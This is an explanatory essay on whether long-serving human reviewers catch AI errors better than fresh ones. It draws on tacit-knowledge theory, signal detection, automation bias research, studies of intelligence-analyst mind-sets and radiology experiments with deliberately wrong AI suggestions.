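# Reviewer Continuity and Tacit Knowledge in Catching AI Errors

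## What reviewer continuity means and how error-catching is measured

Reviewer continuity means having the same person check the same case, site or system over a long period. The usual alternatives are to rotate reviewers on a schedule or hire them by the task. Organisations face this choice more often now that AI systems write code, medical notes and reports that people must check.

Suppose two people review a change that an AI system has written to the part of a program that sends out invoices. One has maintained the program for ten years. The other is a good programmer, hired as a contractor for the day, who has never seen the code. The maintainer stops at a line that rounds a total. It passes the automatic tests, but something about it bothers her, and half an hour later she has worked out that one old customer's accounting software rejects totals rounded that way. The contractor would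 never have found that problem, but he asks why the program skips a password check in one file. The maintainer has scrolled past that gap so many times that she no longer notices it.

The case is invented, and each half is plausible. We have to count errors to find out whether ten years with the same code makes a reviewer catch more of them or fewer overall. Before counting, it helps to be clear about what she has acquired in those years.

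### Tacit knowledge and four kinds of familiarity

The maintainer was bothered before she could say why because she was drawing on tacit knowledge, which is skill or knowledge that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words or rules. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) started from the remark that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". (The better-known version, "we can know more than we can tell", is from his later book *The Tacit Dimension*, as the introductory article *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* notes.) His everyday example is recognizing a familiar face. Any description of a friend will also fit a vast number of strangers, yet you would recognize the friend among them at once.

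Polanyi argued that we rely on details while attending to the whole they make up. If we focus on the details, we tend to lose the whole, as when a player looks at the bat instead of the ball and misses the stroke. He allowed that study can put some of the details into words, but he thought such accounts were always incomplete because the learner still has to discover how to put the pieces together. A handover document will therefore help a new reviewer, but it will probably leave out some of what makes an experienced reviewer stop at a line. Polanyi also pointed out that people can be entirely wrong about how they do the things they do well. Asking experienced reviewers how they catch errors, or whether they do, is therefore a poor substitute for counting the errors they catch.

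Ten years in a job combines several things that can also occur separately, and the word "expert" hides the differences. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 publications on machine-learning systems that involved experts or non-experts, and found that 51 gave no explicit criterion for who counted as an expert. In one of them, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

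*Domain experience* is time spent working in a field. A radiologist who has read mammograms for twenty years has a lot of domain experience, even when she reads the scan of a patient she knows nothing about.

*Case familiarity* is knowledge of one particular patient, codebase, factory, community or country. A man with no medical training who looks after his father may see at once that an AI-written discharge summary lists a drug his father stopped taking in the spring.

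*Model familiarity* is knowledge of how a particular AI system tends to behave and fail, which people gain by using it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) showed in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* that it can exist without the other kinds. They hired nine freelancers through an online platform and asked them which of 60 articles an AI had written. The five who often used language models for writing identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones. The four who did not identified 57% and mislabeled about 52%, which is close to chance, and they were nearly as confident. The researchers recruited four of the five strong performers because their backgrounds resembled that of an early strong performer, so the gap may overstate how well frequent users do in general. Spotting AI authorship is also a different task from spotting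 AI mistakes. The knowledge also had limits. One of the five, who had never used Anthropic's Claude, identified only 80% of that model's articles and mislabeled 30% of the human ones, although three others who had never used it did well.

*Reviewer continuity*, unlike the other three, describes staffing rather than what a person knows. Ideally it produces familiarity, but it may not. A clerk who has approved the same system's payments every morning for six years by pressing a button has perfect continuity and may have learned very little.

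These distinctions affect what we can conclude from a study. If experienced radiologists catch more AI errors than students do, that is a reason to hire radiologists, but not necessarily to keep the same radiologist on the same hospital's scans. A *fresh reviewer*, someone with no earlier involvement in the case, can have just as many years in the field.

### Two jobs and several ways to staff them

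Monitoring is checking an AI system's outputs or actions while it is in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US standards agency NIST, uses the term broadly to include any kind of measurement after a system goes into at least partial operation, from server uptime to effects on society. A reviewer's part in this is to look at what the system did and decide whether to step in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this person as gathering cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify intervening. The cues have to be available, and the reviewer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Long familiarity could plausibly make a reviewer better or worse at noticing and interpreting cues, but it is not much help when the interface hides them.

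Red-teaming is trying to make an AI system fail in order to find its weaknesses. NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* calls it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Passing it does not make a system safe, and CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* stresses that it is only one phase of testing.

A monitor reviews a stream of outputs that are mostly fine and has to notice the rare bad one. A red-teamer invents the cases, and because nobody has a complete list of the flaws, there is no obvious total to score the result against. Researchers can instead count the distinct flaws found per hour, or hide a known flaw in the system and see who finds it. Most of the discussion of rates below applies more directly to monitoring.

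An organisation can give either job to permanent specialists who stay with one system, staff who rotate between systems on a schedule, outside contractors, or crowdworkers hired by the task through an online platform. Employment status is a bad guide to continuity, since a contractor who has returned to the same client every quarter for eight years has more of it than an employee who moves to a different system each spring. The groups also differ in pay, time per item and access to the system's records, all of which could affect how many errors they catch. Rao and colleagues list who should monitor as one of the field's open questions.

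### Hits, false alarms and what they cost

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and two reviewers each check all of them separately. A reviewer's *hit rate* is the share of errors they flag. (The equivalent in medicine, the share of disease cases detected, is called sensitivity.) Their *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs they flag as errors.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
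|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 70% | 50% |
| Correct outputs flagged, of 980 | 49 | 10 |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | about 1% |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 22% | 50% |

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether A or B is the better reviewer. A judges 945 of the 1,000 outputs correctly and B 980, but a person who approved everything without reading it would also get 980 right.

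Which reviewer is better depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. A misses four fewer errors than B but raises 39 more false alarms, so A is better if a missed error is more than 39/4, or about ten, times as bad as a false alarm. Otherwise B is better. One would want A for checking drug doses and B for catching typing slips in an internal newsletter. The choice also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong and both reviewers kept the same rates, A would catch 20 more errors than B and raise about 36 more false alarms, so A would be better as long as a missed error was more than about twice as bad as a false alarm.

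A measure of error-catching should also include the effort of checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI model checked figures in financial drafts, with each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 600 minutes. Checking a whole draft counted as 27 minutes, so it saved time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

There is a subtler problem with hit rates, which is that anyone can raise theirs by flagging more. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, deals with this by separating how well people can tell two kinds of item apart from how ready they are to say "yes". Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates it with two imaginary people in a memory test. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, the other 98% and 50%. Averaging the hits with the correct rejections gives scores of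 84% and 74%, which makes the first person look clearly better. The theory's own measure is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. It comes to about 2.0 for both. On the theory's assumptions they can tell the items apart equally well, and the second is simply readier to say yes.

Reviewers A and B have d′ values of about 2.2 and 2.3, so they hardly differ in ability, and B is if anything slightly better. A just has a lower threshold for raising a flag. A manager could perhaps get A's results from B by changing B's instructions. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose this framework for people who oversee AI. It matters particularly for continuity because if a study reports only that long-serving reviewers flagged more of the errors, we cannot tell whether they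 had become better at distinguishing errors from correct output or just more willing to flag.

A fair comparison also needs equal time and the same errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. This isn't direct evidence about people, but a permanent reviewer with an hour and a crowdworker with four minutes differ in time as well as familiarity. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) found that face-recognition software produced fewer false matches at stricter settings, but people had more trouble spotting those that remained. At the strictest setting, their detection rate was less than half the rate at looser ones. A reviewer's hit rate may therefore fall because the easy errors are gone, even if the reviewer is as skilled as before.

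Even deciding what counts as an error can require familiarity with the case. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory that asked an AI agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent's figures fell within the permitted tolerance, so an automatic check would have passed them. When the researchers went through its steps, they saw that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, although the laboratory's rule is to average each fly and then the group. The figures were acceptable only because that fly happened to be typical. A study that scored only final answers would have counted any objection as a false alarm.

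### Automation bias

People who check a machine's work are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence contradicts it. The term now appears in the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

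*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's instruction without checking it against other information, or even though that information contradicts it. In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students did a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to. Some had an automated aid that announced events but failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave wrong instructions six times, and students followed them 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right.

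The results from the group without the aid make this convincing because they show that the missed events were easy to see. The students with the aid still did better over all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses to the other group's 84, so the aid helped overall. But their mistakes had shifted to the events where the aid failed, and a reviewer of AI is there to catch such failures.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency, a slackening of attention, in both beginners and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. But practice at a task is not the same as years of working with one system, so the effect of those years needs to be tested separately.

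### The ideal test

Imagine a hospital group that uses AI to draft X-ray reports at many sites. It takes a pool of radiologists with similar domain experience and tosses a coin for each one. Heads, the radiologist checks drafts from a single site for two years. Tails, the radiologist moves to another site every three months. All the while researchers slip planted errors into the drafts, mistakes they have inserted on purpose, with the same mix and the same time per draft for everyone. At the end they compare hit rates and false-alarm rates. (They would of course have to correct the planted errors before a draft reached a patient.)

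Assigning reviewers by coin flip matters because, in ordinary working life, the people who stay differ from those who leave. Managers keep good reviewers, bored ones find other jobs, and hard cases tend to go to whoever has been there longest. Any of these could make continuity look better or worse than it is. Planting errors matters because nobody can count the real errors that every reviewer missed, and without that count researchers can't calculate the share caught. But researchers can plant only the errors they think of, and a veteran's advantage may lie in catching others, such as a rounded total that a customer's software rejects.

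Random assignment is feasible in real work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 software maintainers, with an average of five years in their own projects, list 246 real tasks. For nearly all of these tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether the maintainer could use AI. They randomised the tool and measured time, so the result does not bear on continuity, but reviewers could be assigned the same way. A trial of continuity would take longer, because familiarity builds up over months or years, whereas those tasks took about two hours each.

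Few studies vary continuity itself, so other kinds of evidence have to stand in for the ideal test:

- Experiments that give experts and novices deliberately wrong AI advice have planted errors and exact rates. They mostly test domain experience.
- Comparisons of insiders and outsiders who judge the same posts, texts or code get at case familiarity, though the two groups usually differ in other ways as well.
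- Work records show what happens when a reviewer returns to the same code or a doctor to the same patient. This is continuity proper, without the coin toss.
- Rotation rules for inspectors, auditors and bank examiners force people to move whether or not they are doing well, which removes some of the selection. The errors there are human ones.
- Intelligence agencies have long argued over whether analysts should stay with one country, and they have left scored forecasts and official inquiries behind them. The inquiries mostly look at failures, so they say little about how often the same habits worked.

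## Why long familiarity could sharpen or dull a reviewer

The maintainer in the invoice example caught the rounding fault because she had spent ten years with the code, and she overlooked the missing password check for the same reason. Researchers who interviewed firefighters and nurses described how experience lets people see trouble early, while a CIA officer who drew on laboratory studies of perception described how it can stop them seeing trouble at all. Both explanations rest on the expectations an experienced person brings to a case, so both could well be true of the same reviewer.

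### Expectations that make trouble visible

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) studied how fire commanders choose what to do when they may have only seconds. They interviewed 26 firefighters, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult fires and examined 156 moments at which a commander could have acted differently. In more than 80% of these decisions, the commander recognized a familiar type of situation and went straight to the usual response. Fewer than 12% showed any sign of a side-by-side comparison, although the researchers had guessed that commanders under pressure would compare just two options.

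The researchers called this a recognition-primed decision. The commander matches the scene to a type he has built up from many earlier fires. Recognizing the type brings to mind a likely response and expectations about what should happen next. If he has time, he pictures his crew carrying out the response, then uses it, adjusts it or drops it for another.

For someone checking AI output, expectations matter more than speed. At a fire in a plastics factory, one commander aimed his hoses at what he took to be the source. When water reaches the source of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, and he correctly concluded that the fire was burning further inside. A beginner would have seen the same smoke but would not have expected it to change.

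In the same way, experience can help a person notice that something is missing. *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) describes a US naval commander in the 1991 Gulf War who received a report that Iraq had fired a missile in his direction. He prepared his defenses, but noticed that no other ship in the area was sending messages about a missile. He judged that the report was probably false, and it was. *Missing Pieces* (Van Gelder, 2016) summarizes Klein's view that experience creates expectations, often unconscious ones, and that a person notices or feels uneasy when they aren't met. A reviewer might have that reaction to an AI-written discharge summary that never says when the patient should restart a blood thinner. If every sentence in the summary is true, a reviewer who didn't expect a restart date would find nothing to object to.

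*Problem detection* also describes a nurse supervising a trainee in a newborn unit. As the nurse walked past an incubator, she saw that a baby's skin was mottled. The chart showed that the baby's temperature had dropped over four readings, and a heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding. The trainee had noticed the falling temperature too and had turned up the heat, but the nurse fetched a doctor at once. The baby was developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

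This case doesn't support reviewer continuity, because the trainee was the one looking after the baby and the supervisor was passing by. The supervisor had domain experience, but with that baby she was closer to a fresh reviewer than the trainee was. Another case fits continuity better. A nurse who cared for the same premature baby every night noticed fine tremors on one side and suspected seizures. The doctors disagreed. The next night the tremors seemed stronger and more frequent, and by the third she had persuaded a physician to order tests, which showed a severe bleed. If a different nurse had been on duty each night, even a skilled one would have had to get the trend from the notes.

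Interviewees recalled these stories from memory, and Klein and colleagues treat them as a source of hypotheses. They didn't count how often a nurse raised the alarm over a healthy baby, so we can't compare the successes with the false alarms.

### When a reviewer's hunch deserves trust

Gary Klein studied experts he admired, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman documented mistakes of judgment, including those of professionals. They spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that a professional's intuition is trustworthy only under two conditions. The environment must be regular, meaning that it has learnable cues that reliably go with particular outcomes. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and unequivocal feedback.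 An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition can be trusted.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker is regular because good play improves a player's chances, even though any one hand may lose. Long-range political forecasting is not regular, and the two think experience won't help there.

Whether AI output is regular in this sense depends on what the reviewer is looking for. If a customer's accounting software rejects oddly rounded totals, it will probably still reject them next year, whichever model writes the code. Knowledge of the model's habits is more easily outdated. Suppose a reviewer has learned that a model tends to invent citations when its paragraphs turn vague, and the supplier then replaces it with one that invents them in specific paragraphs. Her cue now misleads her, and she may not find out for months. After an update, she should probably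 trust her hunches about the case but not those about the model.

Feedback is harder to get. When a reviewer rejects an output, somebody usually fixes it or argues with her, and she learns whether she was right. When she approves one, she usually hears nothing. She therefore learns about her false alarms but not her misses, which could gradually teach her to flag less. The National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011), a chapter written for US intelligence agencies, gives weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional horse-race handicappers as examples of people who know how far to trust their own judgments, and all of them get a great deal of good feedback. A person who reviews code that breaks the same day gets somewhat similar feedback, unlike a person who reviews AI-written risk assessments for bridges.

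Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early-20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true. Something similar could happen in AI review. If a hospital files the summaries its reviewers approve and checks new summaries against that file, a mistake that slipped through once will look correct when it appears again.

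The need for feedback may be the best theoretical argument for continuity, as distinct from experience in general. Many misses come to light months later. A reviewer who is still on the same system when a customer complains can connect the complaint with the line she approved. If she has moved to another system, she won't hear of it unless somebody tells her. Planted errors could provide some of the same benefit sooner, as long as reviewers immediately see which ones they missed.

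Even so, a reviewer will meet these conditions for some errors and not for others. Kahneman and Klein think professionals are usually expert at only some of their tasks. Auditors who are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices, for example, may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, the maintainer may hear about every billing bug within a week and still be no better than the contractor at finding security holes. The firefighters Klein studied reached such a limit when a huge oil tank ruptured and caught fire at a pumping station. None of the local chiefs had seen anything like it, and for two days they argued over options like beginners. The fire took seven days to contain, and they succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who didn't know the site but had experience with fires of that size and saw at once what to do.

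### How a mind-set hides slow change

Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986. Much of the book concerns mind-sets, the settled expectations through which people interpret new information. He considers mind-sets unavoidable and doesn't regard them as a fault, since nobody could get through a day's reports without some idea of what matters. But he argues that they form quickly and resist change, and that people fit new information into the picture they already have.

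One of his illustrations is a series of drawings in which a man gradually changes into a woman. People who start with the man keep seeing a man well past the point where someone shown a single drawing would see a woman. In another experiment, psychologists projected blurred pictures of everyday things, such as a fire hydrant, and slowly brought them into focus. The longer people had looked at the blur, the sharper the picture had to be before they could recognize it, presumably because they had made an early guess and stuck to it. Warnings help only partly. When experimenters briefly showed people playing cards that included red spades and black hearts, those who knew about the trick cards got better at identifying them, but never as good as they were with normal cards.

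Heuer uses the drawings to explain why an analyst who is new to a country may see something that colleagues with ten years on the same problem have overlooked. The specialists received their information in small pieces, none of which was enough to change their minds, and they rarely looked at all of it at once, as a newcomer has to. The anthropologist Rob Johnston later wrote of a "paradox of expertise" in intelligence work.

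The equivalent in AI review is drift. Suppose a system summarizes customers' complaints and makes them sound slightly milder each month. The permanent reviewer compares Tuesday's summaries with Monday's and sees no difference. A newcomer who reads a complaint next to its summary may ask at once why "furious" has become "concerned". The permanent reviewer could get some of the same benefit by comparing this month's summaries with last year's, and Heuer advises managers to have important questions re-examined from scratch now and then. He also expects an existing view to influence judgment more when the information is ambiguous, so drift in tone should be easier to overlook than drift that makes a test fail.

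Heuer's extrapolation to ten years in one job goes beyond the experiments, which used pictures and lasted minutes. He says only that a newcomer *may* have such insights, and doesn't say how many newcomers had fresh ideas that were wrong. If mind-sets form quickly, the newcomer will soon have one too. An organisation that rotates its reviewers every year might therefore get only a few weeks of fresh perspective from each newcomer, who would remain inexperienced for months.

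Experts are also better equipped to explain away evidence against their views. Klein and colleagues cite research on operators in settings such as nuclear power plants and steel mills, who held on to an interpretation that had been reasonable at first and found reasons to discount the evidence against it. Newly arrived staff often made the correct diagnosis. But the same article describes a nurse who thought a newborn had low blood sugar. A quick test put the level between 45 and 90, and only a reading below 45 counted as critical. She repeated the test several times, wondered whether the test strips were faulty or she had used them wrongly, and finally asked the laboratory to check. The level was 25. She too had explained away the evidence against her view, but she was right, and her persistence probably felt much the same to her as the operators' did to them.

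### Habituation and the cost of contradicting oneself

Habituation is simpler than a mind-set. People respond less to something the more often they encounter it, whatever they believe about it. This probably happened to the maintainer with the missing password check. Frequent false alarms have a similar effect, since they make a real alarm easy to dismiss. When an AI system is right 98% of the time, its reviewer gets used to finding no errors. Moving to another system might help, but anyone who reads similar outputs all day will probably habituate to some extent.

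A long-serving reviewer may also see a fault and keep quiet. Heuer points out that once analysts have committed themselves in writing, both they and their organisation have an interest in standing by the assessment. If the maintainer reports the security gap today, her manager may ask why she approved forty earlier changes to the same file. A loan officer who has to report that a borrower she approved is in trouble faces a similar problem. Reviewing more carefully would not remove the maintainer's incentive to stay quiet. A fresh reviewer has no earlier approvals to defend, which is an advantage even if he is no better at spotting faults.

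The premortem, a technique Kahneman and Klein recommend, might ease this. A team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. Kahneman and Klein had projects in mind, but a review team could imagine that a serious error got through last month and write down what it probably was. The maintainer could then mention the password check without first having to admit to anything.

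### The arithmetic of pairing reviewers

An organisation that can afford two reviewers for each output can pair a veteran with a newcomer. Whether that is better than pairing two veterans depends on how often the two people in each pair miss the same errors. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose two veterans each miss a share p of errors. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss p × p of them. But people who learned the same system in the same way will tend to overlook the same things. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the two miss exactly the same errors. Then

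share missed by both = p² + r·p(1 − p).

The last term is the extra overlap, which disappears when r is 0. When r is 1, the total is p, so the second veteran adds nothing.

If two veterans each miss 20% of errors (p = 0.2) and their misses have a correlation of 0.5 (r = 0.5), both miss the same error 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of the time. If a newcomer who misses 40% of errors replaces one of them, and the newcomer's misses are independent of the remaining veteran's, the pair misses only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. Out of 100 errors, the remaining veteran misses 20, of which the newcomer catches 12 and a second veteran would catch 8.

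The two pairs tie when 0.04 + 0.16r = 0.08, which gives r = 0.25. If the veterans' misses are less correlated than that, the second veteran is the better choice. The comparison depends just as much on the assumption that the newcomer's misses are independent of the veteran's. They will seldom be completely independent, because some errors are hard for everybody. With these figures, a correlation of about 0.2 between the veteran's and newcomer's misses brings their joint miss rate back up to 12%.

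The model leaves out false alarms, and including them can reverse the conclusion. Suppose each veteran wrongly flags 2% of correct outputs and the newcomer 10%, all independently, and someone has to check every output that either member of a pair flags. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 20 errors, the pair with the newcomer catches 0.8 more errors on average than the two veterans but raises about 77 more false alarms, or nearly 100 for each extra error caught.

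The model also treats all errors as equally serious, although those that only a veteran would catch may matter most. It assumes that every flagged error gets corrected, but a veteran may overrule a newcomer. It leaves out that each reviewer could relax because the other is there. It also holds the miss rates constant, although the newcomer is learning. If he learns from the veteran, he will miss fewer errors, but a larger share of them will be ones that she misses too.

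### Predictions that separate the two accounts

If familiarity both sharpens and dulls a reviewer, the gains and losses could cancel out in a veteran's average hit rate. Examining which errors veterans miss, and when, is more useful than measuring that average.

Researchers could plant some errors that break a pattern suddenly and others that develop gradually over months. If expectations sharpen review, veterans should do best on the sudden errors and on outputs that are missing something they should contain. If mind-sets dull review, veterans should do worse than equally qualified new reviewers on the gradual errors.

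A change of model offers another test. Veterans whose skill lay in recognizing the old model's habits should lose that advantage and drop to about the newcomers' level. If they have also acquired a mind-set, they should do worse than newcomers until they unlearn it.

If years of reviewing a system build real skill, d′, the measure of how well someone tells errors from correct output, should rise with experience when reviewers promptly learn what they missed, and rise little or not at all when they don't. If veterans are instead reluctant to contradict their earlier approvals, they should flag both errors and correct output less often, with d′ roughly unchanged, and the effect should disappear when someone else gave the earlier approval. A few weeks away from the system should help a habituated reviewer more than one with a mind-set.

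Klein and colleagues propose an experiment in which people see conclusive contrary evidence either first or after a series of small oddities that they could explain away. The researchers predict that the evidence will have less effect after the oddities, because people become more committed to a view as they defend it, until at some point they suddenly abandon it. If the researchers are right, a veteran AI reviewer who has excused a dozen small slips should be slower to act on a serious one than a colleague who sees the serious one first.

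They also expect people who receive a computer's assessment of a situation to notice early signs of trouble more slowly than people who had to assess it themselves. If that is right, someone who spent ten years writing invoice code before an AI took over the drafting should be a better reviewer than someone who spent ten years approving the AI's drafts.

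## Experiments that give experts deliberately wrong AI advice

Testing those predictions on long-serving reviewers would take years, but a few reading sessions are enough to answer the narrower question of whether people who know a field well are harder to mislead. Researchers show professionals deliberately wrong AI suggestions and count how often the professionals accept them. Radiology suits such experiments because years of practice are easy to count and a biopsy or later scan can usually confirm what an image showed.

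### Wrong categories on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign a BI-RADS category to each of 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. On this standard scale, 1 and 2 mean a benign result, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

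| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category when the suggestion was correct | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct category when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Degree of bias when the suggested category was too high | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The very experienced group had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a report from the radiologists' society RSNA. They correctly read 45.5% of the 12 mammograms with wrong AI suggestions, or five or six each. That was about twice as many as the beginners, who got two or three right, but it still meant getting more than half wrong. The middle group did hardly better than the beginners, which suggests that whatever protects very experienced radiologists takes a long time to acquire.

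The first row of the table shows that the veterans lost no accuracy when the AI was right. A radiologist who resisted wrong suggestions simply by distrusting the AI would also reject good ones, and her accuracy would fall in those cases. The veterans' advantage therefore seems to come from skill at telling good advice from bad, and not just from distrust of the AI.

The radiologists saw an AI suggestion for every mammogram, so we don't know how they would have rated the same 12 on their own. Some of the 12 may have been hard, in which case the veterans did better partly because they read hard mammograms better, with or without an AI.

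### When the AI raises a false alarm

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by having everyone read every case twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The readers were looking for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst and bleed into the brain. The nine readers were three residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, three board-certified radiologists and three board-certified neuroradiologists. In ten of the 20 brain scans, commercial software had marked something harmless, such as a looping vessel, as an aneurysm. The researchers found these errors by searching a clinic's records rather than planting them.

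Each group of three gave 30 ratings of the falsely marked spots. The residents called 19 of them unremarkable without the AI and only 7 with it. With the AI, they also asked for a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The middle group went from 18 unremarkable ratings to 14. The neuroradiologists gave 19 unremarkable ratings both times.

These three were immune while the veterans in the mammography experiment were not, even though two of the three had only four and six years in neuroradiology. The type of error probably explains much of the difference. Kim and colleagues tested only false alarms, which point to a particular spot where an expert can look and recognize a looping vessel. Some of the wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment were also false alarms, in the form of categories that were too high, and these swayed the veterans much less than the beginners, so the two experiments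 roughly agree on false alarms.

The tasks also differed. A neuroradiologist who doubts a mark can build a 3D view of the vessel and check whether it bulges. Choosing between two neighboring BI-RADS categories is more a matter of degree. There may be no single feature to check, so a suggestion can more easily influence the choice.

The study also included only three neuroradiologists. Another three might well have given a different result, and an unchanged total can hide ratings that moved in opposite directions. This study is not enough to conclude that experts are safe from false alarms.

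The AI also helped the residents, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. All three groups read faster with the AI, including the neuroradiologists, who went from about 154 seconds per case to 118. The experiment didn't test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm, so it's unclear whether reading faster made them less thorough. Many of the readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about what it might miss.

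### When the AI misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's NHS, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, read them again with commercial AI software, while cameras tracked their eyes. Fourteen of the mammograms showed cancers that the software had failed to flag. The readers' median sensitivity on those fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

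These were again the software's own mistakes. The comparison is between the same readers with and without AI, so it shows that long experience didn't prevent a large drop, but not whether even more experience would have made the drop smaller.

The eye tracking offers part of an explanation. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that people searched less and so overlooked lesions. But a 6% drop seems small compared with the loss of nearly half the cancers. Some readers may have looked at a faint lesion and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

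The readers did better with AI on 14 healthy mammograms that the software had wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% of them with it and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report, describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the AI. Only two did so with it, even though the software had placed three marks on the image, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. A low score may reassure people more than the mark alarms them.

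So the readers became less willing to call a woman back in both kinds of case, which may explain some of the missed cancers. A Swedish experiment with software from the same company makes this more plausible. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and later with it. With the AI, the radiologists found 75% of the cancers, down from 81%, but cleared 86% of the healthy women, up from 67%. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed.

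On those figures, d′ rose from about 1.3 to about 1.8. The radiologists had become better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but also more reluctant to flag. The researchers had set the software's threshold for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists' own thresholds moved towards it even though half the women whose mammograms they read had cancer. They deferred to the software more often on subtle signs, such as slightly distorted tissue, than on clear ones. A change of threshold probably doesn't fully explain the results of the British experiment, however, because the readers' flagging rate fell by 32 points on the missed cancers and by only 18 on the healthy mammograms.

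Looking less at unmarked areas can be efficient, as long as the software marks the right places. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. On average, the software seems to mark the right places. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a randomized Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening found 5.0. In the British experiment, by contrast, the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms. That experiment measured what happens when the AI fails, which is what matters for choosing a reviewer, but its results can't be used to decide whether a hospital should use AI at all.

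### Heatmaps and two stages of training

Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, led an experiment on whether radiologists resist bad AI advice better when they can see what it is based on. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, and then with AI plus a heatmap. A heatmap is a colored overlay showing which parts of the image most influenced the AI's output. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one step.

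Without heatmaps, the least experienced pair accepted 41.7% (25 of 60) of the altered AI suggestions they saw before making their own decision, and the most experienced pair accepted 30.0% (18 of 60). With heatmaps, the least experienced pair's rate fell to 20.0%, well below the most experienced pair's rate without them. If this holds in a larger group, changing the display protects beginners more than many years of practice would. But the heatmap sessions came last, so practice with the task may also have helped.

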